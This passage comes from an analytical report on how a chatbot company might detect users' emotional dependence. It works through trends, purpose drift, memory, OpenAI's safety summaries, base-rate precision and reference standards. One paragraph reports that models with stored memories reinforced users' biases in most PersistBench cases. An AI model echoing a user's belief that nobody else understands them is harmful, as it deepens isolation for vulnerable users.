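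Fewer mentions of other people might indicate that the chatbot is displacing them. Such mentions are common enough to count. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found information about family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges in 300 people's ChatGPT histories. But short gaps mean little. A user who mentioned someone in 12.8% of her messages, at random, and sent 20 messages a week would mention nobody about one week in 15. A program should also track the number of mentions, not only their share of all messages, because the share would fall if she started using the chatbot for her tax return, even if she mentioned people as often as before.

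### An eight-week record

Suppose that Ruth starts 20 conversations a week, one for each subject, and that a classifier marks the ones in which she seeks comfort. The table gives two invented versions of the next eight weeks. In one, she gradually turns to the chatbot more. In the other, her sister goes into hospital at the start of week 5.

| Week | Comfort-seeking conversations, gradual change | Comfort-seeking conversations, sister in hospital |
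|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| 2 | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| 3 | 6 (30%) | 4 (20%) |
| 4 | 6 (30%) | 4 (20%) |
| 5 | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) |
| 6 | 10 (50%) | 12 (60%) |
| 7 | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) |
| 8 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |

The usual way to compute a trend is to fit the straight line that comes closest to the points. If t is the number of the week and y is the percentage for that week, the slope of the line is:

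slope = Σ(t − 4.5)(y − 40) ÷ Σ(t − 4.5)²

Here 4.5 is the average week, 40 is the average percentage, and Σ means summing over all eight weeks. Both versions give a slope of 280 ÷ 42, or about 6.7 percentage points a week. Since their averages are also equal, the two fitted lines are identical, rising from 17% in the first week to 63% in the last. A detector that kept only the line could not tell a slow change in Ruth's habits from a family emergency.

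The shape of the record is more informative than its slope. *Beyond Her* used the Mann-Kendall test, which checks only whether the later value in each pair of time points is higher or lower. In the gradual version, the later week is higher in 24 of the 28 pairs and never lower. In the hospital version, it is higher in 16 pairs and lower in 6, because Ruth needs less comfort after the first shock.

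Even so, the shape of the record doesn't establish the cause. If Ruth's sister had been getting slowly worse since week 3, the record might look like the gradual one. Dependence can also start with a crisis. In week 8 of the hospital version, Ruth still seeks comfort in half of her conversations, and the company would need several more weeks to see whether she returns to 20%. Zhu and colleagues describe a Reddit user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year, during a period of isolation and personal stress. The stress may have led to the attachment, and the attachment may have prolonged the isolation, but the message count would be the same either way.

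The content of the conversations would help more. If Ruth had started writing about visiting hours and test results in week 5, a classifier run on the messages around the sudden rise could identify the likely reason for it.

### The slopes of heavy voice users

Phang and colleagues computed trends of this kind for real users in their 2025 study of ChatGPT. They followed heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for up to three months. For each day, they calculated the share of a person's voice conversations that triggered a given classifier from EmoClassifiersV1, their set of detectors for emotional cues. They then fitted a straight line to each person's daily shares for each classifier and used its slope to summarise the change.

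The researchers sorted users into three groups: those who triggered a classifier less over time, those who never triggered it or hardly changed, and those who triggered it more. They plotted slopes only for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the cohort. Most slopes were flat or downward, but a small share of people had rising rates. Each grouping applies to one classifier, so the same person could trigger one classifier more over time and another less.

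The downward slopes may partly result from how the researchers chose the users. People entered the cohort on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode, and the researchers followed them from then on. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours on a terrible day will probably have calmer days afterwards. If days of unusually heavy use are also unusually emotional, many users would seem to improve even if their longer-term habits had not changed.

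Individual slopes are also noisy, because on a day with one conversation the share can only be 0% or 100%. With 25 classifiers and about 3,000 users with enough days, there were about 75,000 slopes. If a company tested each one at the usual 5% level, it could find as many as 3,750 apparent trends even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Researchers can correct for this. In the 14-day companion trial, the number of turns per conversation seemed to fall by 0.5% a day, but the fall was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tested nine measures.

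Phang and colleagues could not determine why some people's rates rose. They had only observed people's use, and lacked the information about users' lives needed to separate the effects of the model's behaviour from those of outside events. A man's rate could have risen just as quickly because his marriage was ending as because the chatbot had started to call him "honey".

A company could rule out some explanations by comparing users. A model update reaches many people at once, whereas divorces and illnesses happen at different times. If everyone's rate rose in the week of an update, the update is the likely cause, and the company could subtract the average change before looking for unusual individuals. Giving the new version to a random half of users first would be even better. Neither method would reveal whether a particular person had just been bereaved.

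### From tasks to feelings

A change in what someone uses a chatbot for may be more informative than a change in how much they use it. The main evidence is the one-year study by Suh and colleagues, which linked strong motives for using AI to later problematic use. In August 2024, at the end of a five-week experiment, participants rated four motives: escape, company, entertainment and practical help. A year later, 114 of the original 149 answered questions about problematic use, how often they used AI and what they used it for.

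To estimate how much of the link between motives and problems ran through purpose or frequency, which is called an indirect effect, the researchers multiplied two associations, one between the earlier motive and the third variable, and one between the third variable and problematic use among people with equal motivation. On a scale where 1 is one standard deviation, the results for overall motivation were:

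- through emotional purpose: 0.58 × 0.55 = 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.44)
- through frequency of use: 0.33 × 0.29 = 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16)

The pattern held even for practical motives, which were linked to later problems almost entirely through the use of AI for emotional purposes. Suh and colleagues infer that people who come to AI for practical help may still be at risk if they drift towards using it to manage their feelings. They suggest that operators watch for this drift in conversation logs instead of trying to identify vulnerable people at sign-up.

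The study did not observe any drift, though the suggestion is reasonable. The researchers asked about purpose only in the final survey, so a person who used AI for comfort in 2025 might have done so all along. They also had no earlier measure of problematic use, so some people may have turned to AI for comfort because they were already struggling. One of the two questions about emotional purpose was whether people used AI "to overcome certain difficulties", which could include practical problems such as a broken spreadsheet.

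The comparison may also understate how much frequency matters. The researchers had no logs, so they used each person's highest self-reported frequency on any single platform. Someone who used one chatbot every day would get the same score as someone who used four every day. Rough measures usually have weaker associations with outcomes than precise measures do, so actual hours of use might have shown a stronger association.

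Very few participants had a serious problem. Only seven averaged above the midpoint of the five-point scale, and the highest score was 3.9. People who dropped out were more likely to have reported a mental health condition at the start. The researchers also removed the questionnaire's items on anxiety when unable to use the chatbot and on failed attempts to cut down, because these items overlapped with another measure in the survey. The outcome measure therefore left out one of the clearest signs of trouble regulating use.

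The original experiment suggests that emotional conversations alone may not be enough to cause problems. The researchers assigned 89 people to use chatbots for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day. A year later, the remaining members of that group did not differ detectably from the other participants in problematic use.

Karnam and colleagues observed users' purposes changing in transcripts. Their 300 participants had requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them, giving the researchers about 825,000 exchanges from between December 2022 and January 2026. A language model labelled the chatbot's role in each exchange as assistant, adviser or companion. On average, the companion share of a person's exchanges rose from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% by mid-2025.

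But the product changed over the same period. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, with audio features, in May 2024, and people treated the chatbot as a companion in 35% of audio exchanges, compared with 14% of the others. The share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language rose from about 30% to 60%, while the share of users' messages that treated it as human stayed between 20% and 30%. Some of the drift may therefore have come from changes in ChatGPT. Only 72% of the role labels in a test sample were correct. Constant errors would not create a trend, but the labelling model might have mistaken the more casual style of spoken conversation for companionship.

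Karnam and colleagues had no measure of problematic use, and Suh and colleagues had no transcripts, so neither study tested purpose drift as a possible marker. Researchers could test it by collecting donated chat histories from people who also answer questionnaires several times over a year, then checking whether the drift comes before problematic use.

Such a marker could help because people often fail to notice the change themselves. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had first used the chatbots for tasks such as work or school assignments. One realised that their use had changed only when they wondered why a conversation had been so upsetting. A log might have shown the change as it happened, which a questionnaire would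 not have done.

Many people whose chatbot use drifts over time are probably fine. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes users who alternate between practical and emotional conversations, including a father who began asking ChatGPT for medical advice after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one person used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to make sense of social interactions and then no longer needed it. A detector that flagged this use as a growing problem in the third month would have been wrong. Vecchione and colleagues add that apparent overreliance may reflect a lack of other care, as with one participant who stopped going to therapy because of the cost.

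### Carrying evidence from one session to the next

A language model doesn't retain earlier conversations by itself. The company has to store some record of them and supply it to the model later, and what the company stores determines which patterns it can find.

The most complete option is to keep the raw transcripts with their timestamps. If researchers improve the definition of compulsive return, the company can run a new classifier over old conversations. It can also find in them that Ruth works nights. But reading months of transcripts for every user is expensive, and a long history may not fit into a model's input. Karnam and colleagues' labelling model failed on some individual conversations because they were too long.

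Many chatbots already have a general memory, which saves facts about the user to make later answers more helpful. It might save that Ruth has a sister and works nights, which would be the innocent explanation for her sessions at six in the morning. It would be less likely to save her remark about meaning to skip a day, because that doesn't help the chatbot word a message.

General memory can still connect scattered clues. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems on invented users who revealed parts of a sensitive fact in separate sessions. With every system, it found cases where the parts were combined into a fact the user had never stated in any one session. This can happen when the system merges clues into one record, updates an old record with new information, or retrieves several records for the same task. The study was about a privacy risk, but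 the same process could connect Ruth's three failed attempts to stop.

A chatbot that remembers more may become worse at responding to dependence. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on cases in which stored memories could lead them to reinforce a user's biases, and the median failure rate was 97%. If a chatbot had stored a user's belief that nobody else understands them, it might be more likely to agree with that belief.

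A third option is to store only labels. After each conversation, a classifier saves a date and a result, such as "seeks support: yes", and the company can compute trends without keeping a second copy of the text. Phang and colleagues worked this way, linking labels to user identifiers without storing the conversations for their study. Labels are compact and easy to count, but nobody can check whether one is wrong without the conversation. If the company replaces its classifier, the labels may also change suddenly even though users' behaviour hasn't.

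The fourth option is a short written note about a specific risk. Unlike a label, it can record the circumstances, for example that Ruth said she was joking.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the short notes of this kind that OpenAI uses, called "safety summaries". They record facts from earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. For example, a user might hint in one conversation at wanting to hurt someone, then ask about that person's routine in another. The question might seem harmless unless the chatbot has a note about the first conversation.

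A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. OpenAI says that their scope is narrow and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are not meant for personalisation or long-term memory. OpenAI also says it keeps them only for a limited time, but the announcement does not give the period. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when the model should create a summary, how much earlier context might be relevant and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to this context by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or suggesting something safer.

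OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations. When the risk became clear only across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, where earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request, they improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

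These figures suggest that the approach helps, but they don't show how well it works overall. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The company chose difficult cases, so the gains in everyday use may be smaller. It also doesn't report how often the model writes a summary about someone who is not at risk.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect several later conversations. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries, so the summaries do not seem to make the chatbot noticeably worse.

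OpenAI limits the summaries to self-harm and harm to others, so they do not cover dependence. It names biology and cybersecurity as areas where it may try similar methods. The company had already recognised dependence as a safety problem in October 2025, when its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* listed emotional reliance as one of three areas for improvement and mentioned reminders to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes the accompanying test, which checks whether the model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. A model could pass that test without detecting that a user has come back after trying to quit.

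By early December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI had extended the summaries to dependence. Other companies may keep such notes without publicising them. When OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, it extended its separate system of alerts to parents to cover eating disorders, but it deals with overuse mainly through hours that parents can block, according to Elgan (2026) in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. The alerts seem unreliable even when the signs are much more explicit than those of dependence usually are. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and received no alerts.

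To cover dependence, the summaries would have to accumulate evidence, because one remark about skipping a day justifies very little, whereas one statement about suicide can justify caution the next day. A useful note about Ruth might read, "Planned to take a break on 3 March, 19 March and 2 April; returned within two days each time; works nights; no mention of lost sleep." The company would have to keep such a note for months, which conflicts with OpenAI's promise to keep summaries only briefly and raises stronger privacy objections.

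## Why rare conditions produce mostly false alarms

Most of the users a detector checks will not be dependent, however much evidence the company keeps about them. Each of these users could be falsely flagged, so if dependence is rare enough, false alarms will outnumber correct flags even when the detector is very accurate.

### From prevalence to precision

Precision depends on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. If a share p of all users is dependent, the detector correctly flags a share equal to sensitivity × p. It also wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

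precision = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Suppose a company checks one million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are dependent. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 flags are correct.

| Prevalence | Specificity | Dependent users flagged | Other users flagged | Precision |
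|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 10% | 99% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

As a rule of thumb, correct flags outnumber false ones only if the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) is lower than the prevalence. With 90% sensitivity and 0.15% prevalence, specificity must be above about 99.86%. If 0.15% of a chatbot company's users were dependent and its detector was as good as the French model for sports betting, racing and poker (76% sensitivity and 78% specificity), about one flag in 200 would be correct.

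A flag with 12% precision is still informative. If Ruth were a randomly chosen user, the chance that she was dependent would be 0.15% before the check and 12% after a flag, which is about 80 times higher. But there would still be an 88% chance that the flag was wrong.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". One sign OpenAI looks for is exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to unhealthy dependence. The company also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users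 belong to more than one of these groups.

In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, such a test would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one.

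Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the 0.15% rate to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and estimated that 1.2 million people had a potentially unhealthy bond with it. The article expressed hope that OpenAI would publish new data within a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new rate for attachment. By December the number was 1.2 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, though someone with several accounts or devices may count more than once. The old rate applied to 1.2 billion users would give 1.8 million people, but ChatGPT has changed since October 2025, and OpenAI warned at the time that its estimates "may change materially".

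In the closest newer measurement, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe reliance on Claude in about one in 390 conversations in December 2025. They also found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. These rates are hard to compare with OpenAI's because they are per conversation rather than per user and the definitions differ.

OpenAI's estimate also covers only one week. It would miss a dependent person who wrote nothing revealing that week, and it might count someone who relied heavily on ChatGPT for a few days after a breakup. So the share of users with a lasting problem could be higher or lower than 0.15%.

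### From flags to true prevalence

The 0.15% is the result of a measurement, so it may include the measurement's errors. OpenAI doesn't report the sensitivity or specificity of its method, or whether it corrected the estimate for mistakes. The calculation for one million users treated 0.15% as the true prevalence. Suppose instead that it is the raw share of users whom a detector flagged. That share combines correct and false flags:

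flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A detector with 99% specificity could not have produced a flag rate of 0.15%, because it would flag about 1% of users even if nobody were dependent. At that specificity, the formula gives a negative prevalence. A raw flag rate of 0.15% requires a specificity of at least 99.85%, and at exactly 99.85% every flag is a false alarm. The table gives the true prevalence for higher specificities.

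| Specificity | True prevalence if sensitivity is 90% | True prevalence if sensitivity is 20% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.90% | 0.06% | 0.25% | 33% |
| 99.95% | 0.11% | 0.50% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.16% | 0.70% | 93% |
| 100% | 0.17% | 0.75% | 100% |

The same flag rate could therefore mean that nobody is dependent, or that five times as many people are dependent as the detector flagged. With 90% sensitivity, assuming a specificity of 99.95% instead of 99.90% doubles the estimated prevalence. OpenAI likewise notes that small differences in how it measures such rare events can significantly affect the numbers.

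Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelled data. If a detector flags none of n users known to be healthy, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 healthy users without a false flag.

The figure for Claude has a similar weakness. The 3,850 conversations rated as showing moderate or severe reliance were about 3.7% of the roughly 105,000 that passed the first screening. If the model had wrongly given 3.7% of those 105,000 that rating, it could have produced the whole total without one real case. This is very unlikely, because the summaries of these conversations describe quite explicit dependence. But the researchers checked the ratings on only 50 conversations, which is too few to rule out that a large share of the 3,850 were errors.

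### A published detector at its natural rate

Nguyen and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for a real detector. Their best detector of dependence on the chatbot for comfort or support had 79.3% precision and 77.5% recall when 20% of the messages showed the behaviour. In 100 messages, it would find 15 or 16 of the 20 cases and wrongly flag about four of the other 80, a false-positive rate of about 5%.

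In the full set of transcripts, only 178 of 12,726 user turns (1.4%) showed this behaviour. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the detector would correctly flag 138 turns and wrongly flag about 635. Its precision would fall to 18%, and its F1 score would fall from 0.78 to 0.29.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because half the test's negative examples showed another, easily confused behaviour from the taxonomy. In the full set, only about 1,065 of the 12,548 negative turns did. If the detector made all its mistakes on such turns, it would produce about 108 false flags in the full set instead of 635, and its precision would be 56%. The true precision is probably between 18% and 56%.

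These numbers apply to users of companion apps. On a general-purpose chatbot, most messages are about things like recipes and code, so the false-positive rate would presumably be much lower than 5%. But the behaviour would also be rarer. If 0.03% of messages showed the behaviour and the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest, fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

### Errors over hundreds of messages

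False positives accumulate over a user's whole history, just as they do in a long conversation. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance that an unaffected user gets at least one false flag in n messages is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, the chance of at least one false flag is about 5% after 50 messages, 39% after 500 and 99% after 5,000. If Ruth sends 20 messages each morning, five mornings a week, she will reach 500 in five weeks. To keep the chance of a false flag over 500 messages down to 0.1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about two harmless messages in a million.

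Real errors are not independent. Someone writing a vampire romance may set off the same false alarm every evening, while someone who only asks for recipes may never set one off. If errors cluster like this, fewer than 39% of unaffected users will get a false flag, but some will get dozens.

OpenAI's rates of 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of weekly users suggest that flagged messages cluster among certain users. If the company counts every user with at least one flagged message, flags scattered at random would produce these rates if people sent an average of only five messages a week. The real average is probably higher, in which case the flagged messages must be concentrated among fewer people than random scattering would produce. Dependent users may reveal their dependence repeatedly, or the detector may repeatedly misclassify messages from the same people.

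### Reducing false alarms

The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence before flagging a message, but Nguyen and colleagues' results show that this can miss most real cases. The GLM configuration that found only 15% of the cases of dependence for comfort had a precision of 92.9% in the test. In the full set of transcripts, it would correctly flag 26 turns, wrongly flag about 35, and miss 152 of the 178 cases. Its precision would be just over 42%, compared with 18% for the best detector by F1. The 42% estimate is uncertain because the published values match a test with 13 correct flags and one false one. A second false flag would have lowered the estimate to about 27%.

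A company could also require several flags before it judges a user to be dependent. Suppose an unaffected user sends 500 messages, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and a dependent user writes four revealing messages, each with an 80% chance of a correct flag. The table shows the results at 0.15% prevalence as the required number of flags increases. It leaves out false flags on the dependent users' other messages.

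| Flags required | Unaffected users flagged | Dependent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 9% | 97% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 82% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.17% | 41% | 26% |

Requiring four flags removes nearly all of the false alarms, but the company then misses most of the dependent users, and three-quarters of its flags are still wrong. It would also miss anyone who admitted only once that they couldn't stop. The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent. If Ruth mentions every week that nobody else is awake, and the detector misreads the remark each time, four flags are hardly better evidence than one.

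Two-stage screening uses a cheap detector to select users for a more careful check. In the example of one million users, the detector with 99% specificity flagged 11,335 people, 12% of whom were dependent. Suppose a second check has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. It would keep 1,215 of the dependent users and about 500 of the others, raising precision to 71%. A fairly modest second check can improve precision this much because dependence is much more common among the people it examines than among all users. However, it would miss 135 dependent users whom the detector had flagged, lowering overall sensitivity from 90% to 81%.

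OpenAI already uses a two-stage process for self-harm. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate someone whom the company may notify in a crisis. If an automated system detects a serious concern, a small, specially trained team reviews the situation before OpenAI notifies the contact. The company aims to finish each review in under an hour and acknowledges that no system is perfect.

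Human review of dependence could be far more work. If the detector flagged 11,335 users per million, a service with 900 million users would have more than 10 million cases to review. Reviewers who saw only the same messages as the detector might also make the same mistakes. Review would be more useful if it added new evidence, for example by asking users about their sleep or whether they had tried to cut down.

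The last remedy is to check only groups in which dependence is more common, such as people who use a chatbot for emotional support. These groups are large, and include nearly a third of adult users in the study that Gawel reports. Surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2026, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found lower rates in the United States, where 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% of adults use them for companionship. Pew's rates are lower partly because they include people who don't use chatbots at all. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relays a New York Times report that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and that nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems.

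A detector is most likely to make mistakes about users who seek emotional support. Suppose that 100,000 of the million users seek it, including all 1,500 dependent users. The detector finds 1,350 of the dependent users. It wrongly flags 5% of the others who seek support (4,925 people), but only 0.1% of the 900,000 who don't (900 people). Although its overall specificity is 99.4%, its precision is 19%, and 85% of its false alarms are about people who seek support.

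If the company checked only the 100,000 users who seek support, prevalence would rise tenfold, from 0.15% to 1.5%. If specificity stayed at 99.4%, precision would rise to about 70%. But specificity within this group is only 95%, because the check would exclude the users whom the detector already classified accurately, so precision would rise to just 22%.

Sharma and colleagues found that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A company might therefore reasonably focus on users who have personal conversations, but it would then miss people who depend on a chatbot only for tasks such as coding.

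## What could count as the truth about a user

Calculating a detector's precision or sensitivity requires a reference standard, an independent measure of which users are dependent. The choice of standard determines what a good score means. Nguyen and colleagues compared their classifier's output with the judgments of people who had read the same conversations, as did Sharma and colleagues. Phang and colleagues used a small set of example conversations and a survey. None of these teams compared a classifier's output with a clinician's interview of the user.

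### Agreement with human readers

Human readers are a good standard for whether a program understands language. If the readers and the program both take a sentence as a claim that the chatbot is irreplaceable, the program has read it as people do. But their agreement doesn't show whether the user is dependent. Ruth's two friends read the same messages and came to opposite conclusions because she had not typed the facts that would settle the question. If five annotators all sided with the worried friend, a detector that copied them would get a perfect score, even if Ruth was sleeping eight hours a day and was not dependent.

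Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are dependent. People who read the transcripts pick out 60 of them, along with 90 users who are not dependent but write dramatically. A detector that gave exactly the same answers would have an F1 score of 1 when tested against these readers' labels. Its recall against the truth would be 60% and its precision 40%, for an F1 score of 0.48.

More readers wouldn't solve this, because they would all lack the same facts. Expert readers would help only a little. A psychiatrist might notice signs that a student would miss, but couldn't learn from the transcript whether Ruth still answers her phone in the afternoon.

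### Ranking the standards

Other standards use facts from outside the conversation. The table ranks six standards from most to least trustworthy for deciding whether Ruth is dependent now.

| Reference standard | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical interview | How often she has tried to cut down, and what her use has cost her | She may play down her use; clinicians have no official criteria |
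| Report from someone who knows her | Her sister may have noticed that she no longer answers calls | Her sister sees only part of her life and may dislike chatbots |
| Questionnaire | Her answers to fixed questions about control and harm | She may lack insight, or the questions may not fit her |
| Later harm | Sick leave, a lost job or a failed course | Many things cause these, and they may come years later |
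| Her own view | Whether she considers herself dependent | People mean different things by the word |
| Readers of her transcripts | How her messages sound to other people | She may never have typed the facts that matter |

An interview is the strongest candidate because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. If a user says she has trouble stopping, a clinician can ask when it last happened, how long she had meant to stay and whether she slept afterwards. But neither the DSM nor the ICD-11 recognises a disorder of chatbot use, so interviewers would have to adapt existing criteria, such as the ICD-11's for gaming disorder. Researchers would also have to measure how often two interviewers agree about the same person.

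Friends and relatives can see things that the company can't. Milton and colleagues' survey of 290 young adults also collected descriptions of other people whom respondents considered dependent. One respondent knew somebody who had to pause in every conversation to look things up with AI. Another knew a parent who had asked a chatbot for their children's daily routine. The respondent took this as a sign that the parent was struggling, but plenty of competent parents might ask the same thing. A third hated getting replies that a chatbot had written. These informants supply useful observations, but their opinions of chatbots may bias their judgement.

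Later harm, such as losing a job, depends least on anyone's opinion and would be the best standard for a program meant to predict harm. It ranks lower for detecting dependence because people lose jobs for many reasons, and a dependent person may keep theirs for years.

### What the questionnaires measure

Questionnaires are the cheapest standard that covers a person's life outside the chat. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) comes closest to the definition of unhealthy dependence, because its items cover both control and harm. The items Milton and colleagues adapted include opening a chatbot without meaning to, losing sleep, and hiding the extent of one's use from family, friends or therapists. Yu and colleagues linked PCUS scores to depression and distress, but those measures were also self-reported.

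The ADS-9, a nine-item affective dependence scale, originally measured dependence on other people. One adapted item is "When an AI chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". This makes sense for a husband who has stopped talking, but less sense for a chatbot that answers every message. Someone who can't write an email without a chatbot's help could truthfully disagree with it.

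The AI Dependence Scale, which Huang and colleagues (2024) used in a study of adolescents, includes the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and another about feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without them. LLM-D12, a 12-item scale from 2025, gives one score for relying on a language model for tasks and decisions and another for treating it as a companion. Separate scores suit a detector better than a combined one because the two kinds of dependence look different in conversation.

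A reliable questionnaire can still be the wrong standard. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people who had emotional ties to an AI, turned their descriptions into statements, and tested the statements on 673 Chinese users. The resulting Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) has 20 items in four groups:

- Emotional realism, such as "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me".
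- Separation anxiety, such as being heartbroken if the AI no longer recognised the user after an update.
- Emotional investment, such as sharing one's daily life with the AI or comforting it.
- Romantic intimacy, such as "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI".

People who called their AI a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.17 out of 5 on the inventory, compared with 2.23 for those who called it a tool or assistant. So the inventory separates people who say they feel a bond from people who don't. Among the 474 users with an emotional relationship to an AI, higher scores also correlated with saying that the AI made their lives more meaningful and hopeful (r = 0.53).

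None of the HAABI's 20 items concerns lost sleep, neglected work or failed attempts to stop. Chen and colleagues treat the bond as neither healthy nor unhealthy in itself and set no cutoff score. A company that defined dependence as a high HAABI score would mostly find people who love their companion and think it is good for them.

Testing a detector usually requires labeling each person as dependent or not dependent, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. Phang and colleagues avoided this with the ADS-9 and the PCUS by averaging each person's answers and studying how the averages changed.

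Even a good cutoff could be useless if the condition is rare. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 90% of dependent people and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as dependent. Among a million users, 1,500 of them dependent, it would label 1,350 dependent users correctly and 49,925 other users wrongly. A perfect detector would flag only the 1,500 dependent users, but judged against the questionnaire, it would appear to have found only 1,350 of 51,275 cases, a recall of less than 3%.

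### People who call themselves dependent

Asking people directly whether they are dependent gives a different answer from using the questionnaires. In Milton and colleagues' survey, the 74 people who said they felt dependent scored, overall, on the "disagree" side of every existing dependence measure, as did the other 216. The table gives median answers to some of the items, where 1 is the strongest disagreement.

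| Item, shortened | Highest possible answer | Felt dependent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming fully absorbed | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Always needing chatbots to be available | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Relying on them too much | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Feeling uneasy or upset without them | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Finding use difficult to control | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Trying to cut down and failing | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Losing sleep | 4 | 1 | 1 |
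| Interference with school, work or social life | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match young adults' experience of dependence. They want new measures based on how users understand it, including their worries about losing skills and confidence.

The scales leave out something important, because none of the survey's dependence items covers a loss of skill. But the mismatch may also mean that many of the 74 did not have unhealthy dependence. More than half gave the lowest possible answer on difficulty controlling their use, and more than half did so on interference with the rest of their lives. Most even disagreed that they relied on chatbots too much. To keep the survey neutral, the researchers had mentioned that people can be "dependent" on glasses to see. Someone with that comparison in mind could call themselves dependent without seeing it as a problem.

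The survey can't show how the complete questionnaires would have classified these people, because the researchers removed overlapping items and changed some of the answer scales. But it does show that the choice of label matters a great deal. A detector trained on the 74 self-descriptions would probably learn to detect frequent, enthusiastic, practical use. One trained on people who report losing sleep and failing to control their use would have to detect something else, and this sample contains very few examples of such people.

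### The 28-day trial

OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab let researchers compare the same people's messages, usage and questionnaires. Phang and colleagues report that 2,539 people joined and 981 completed it. Each participant received a ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and $100 for finishing.

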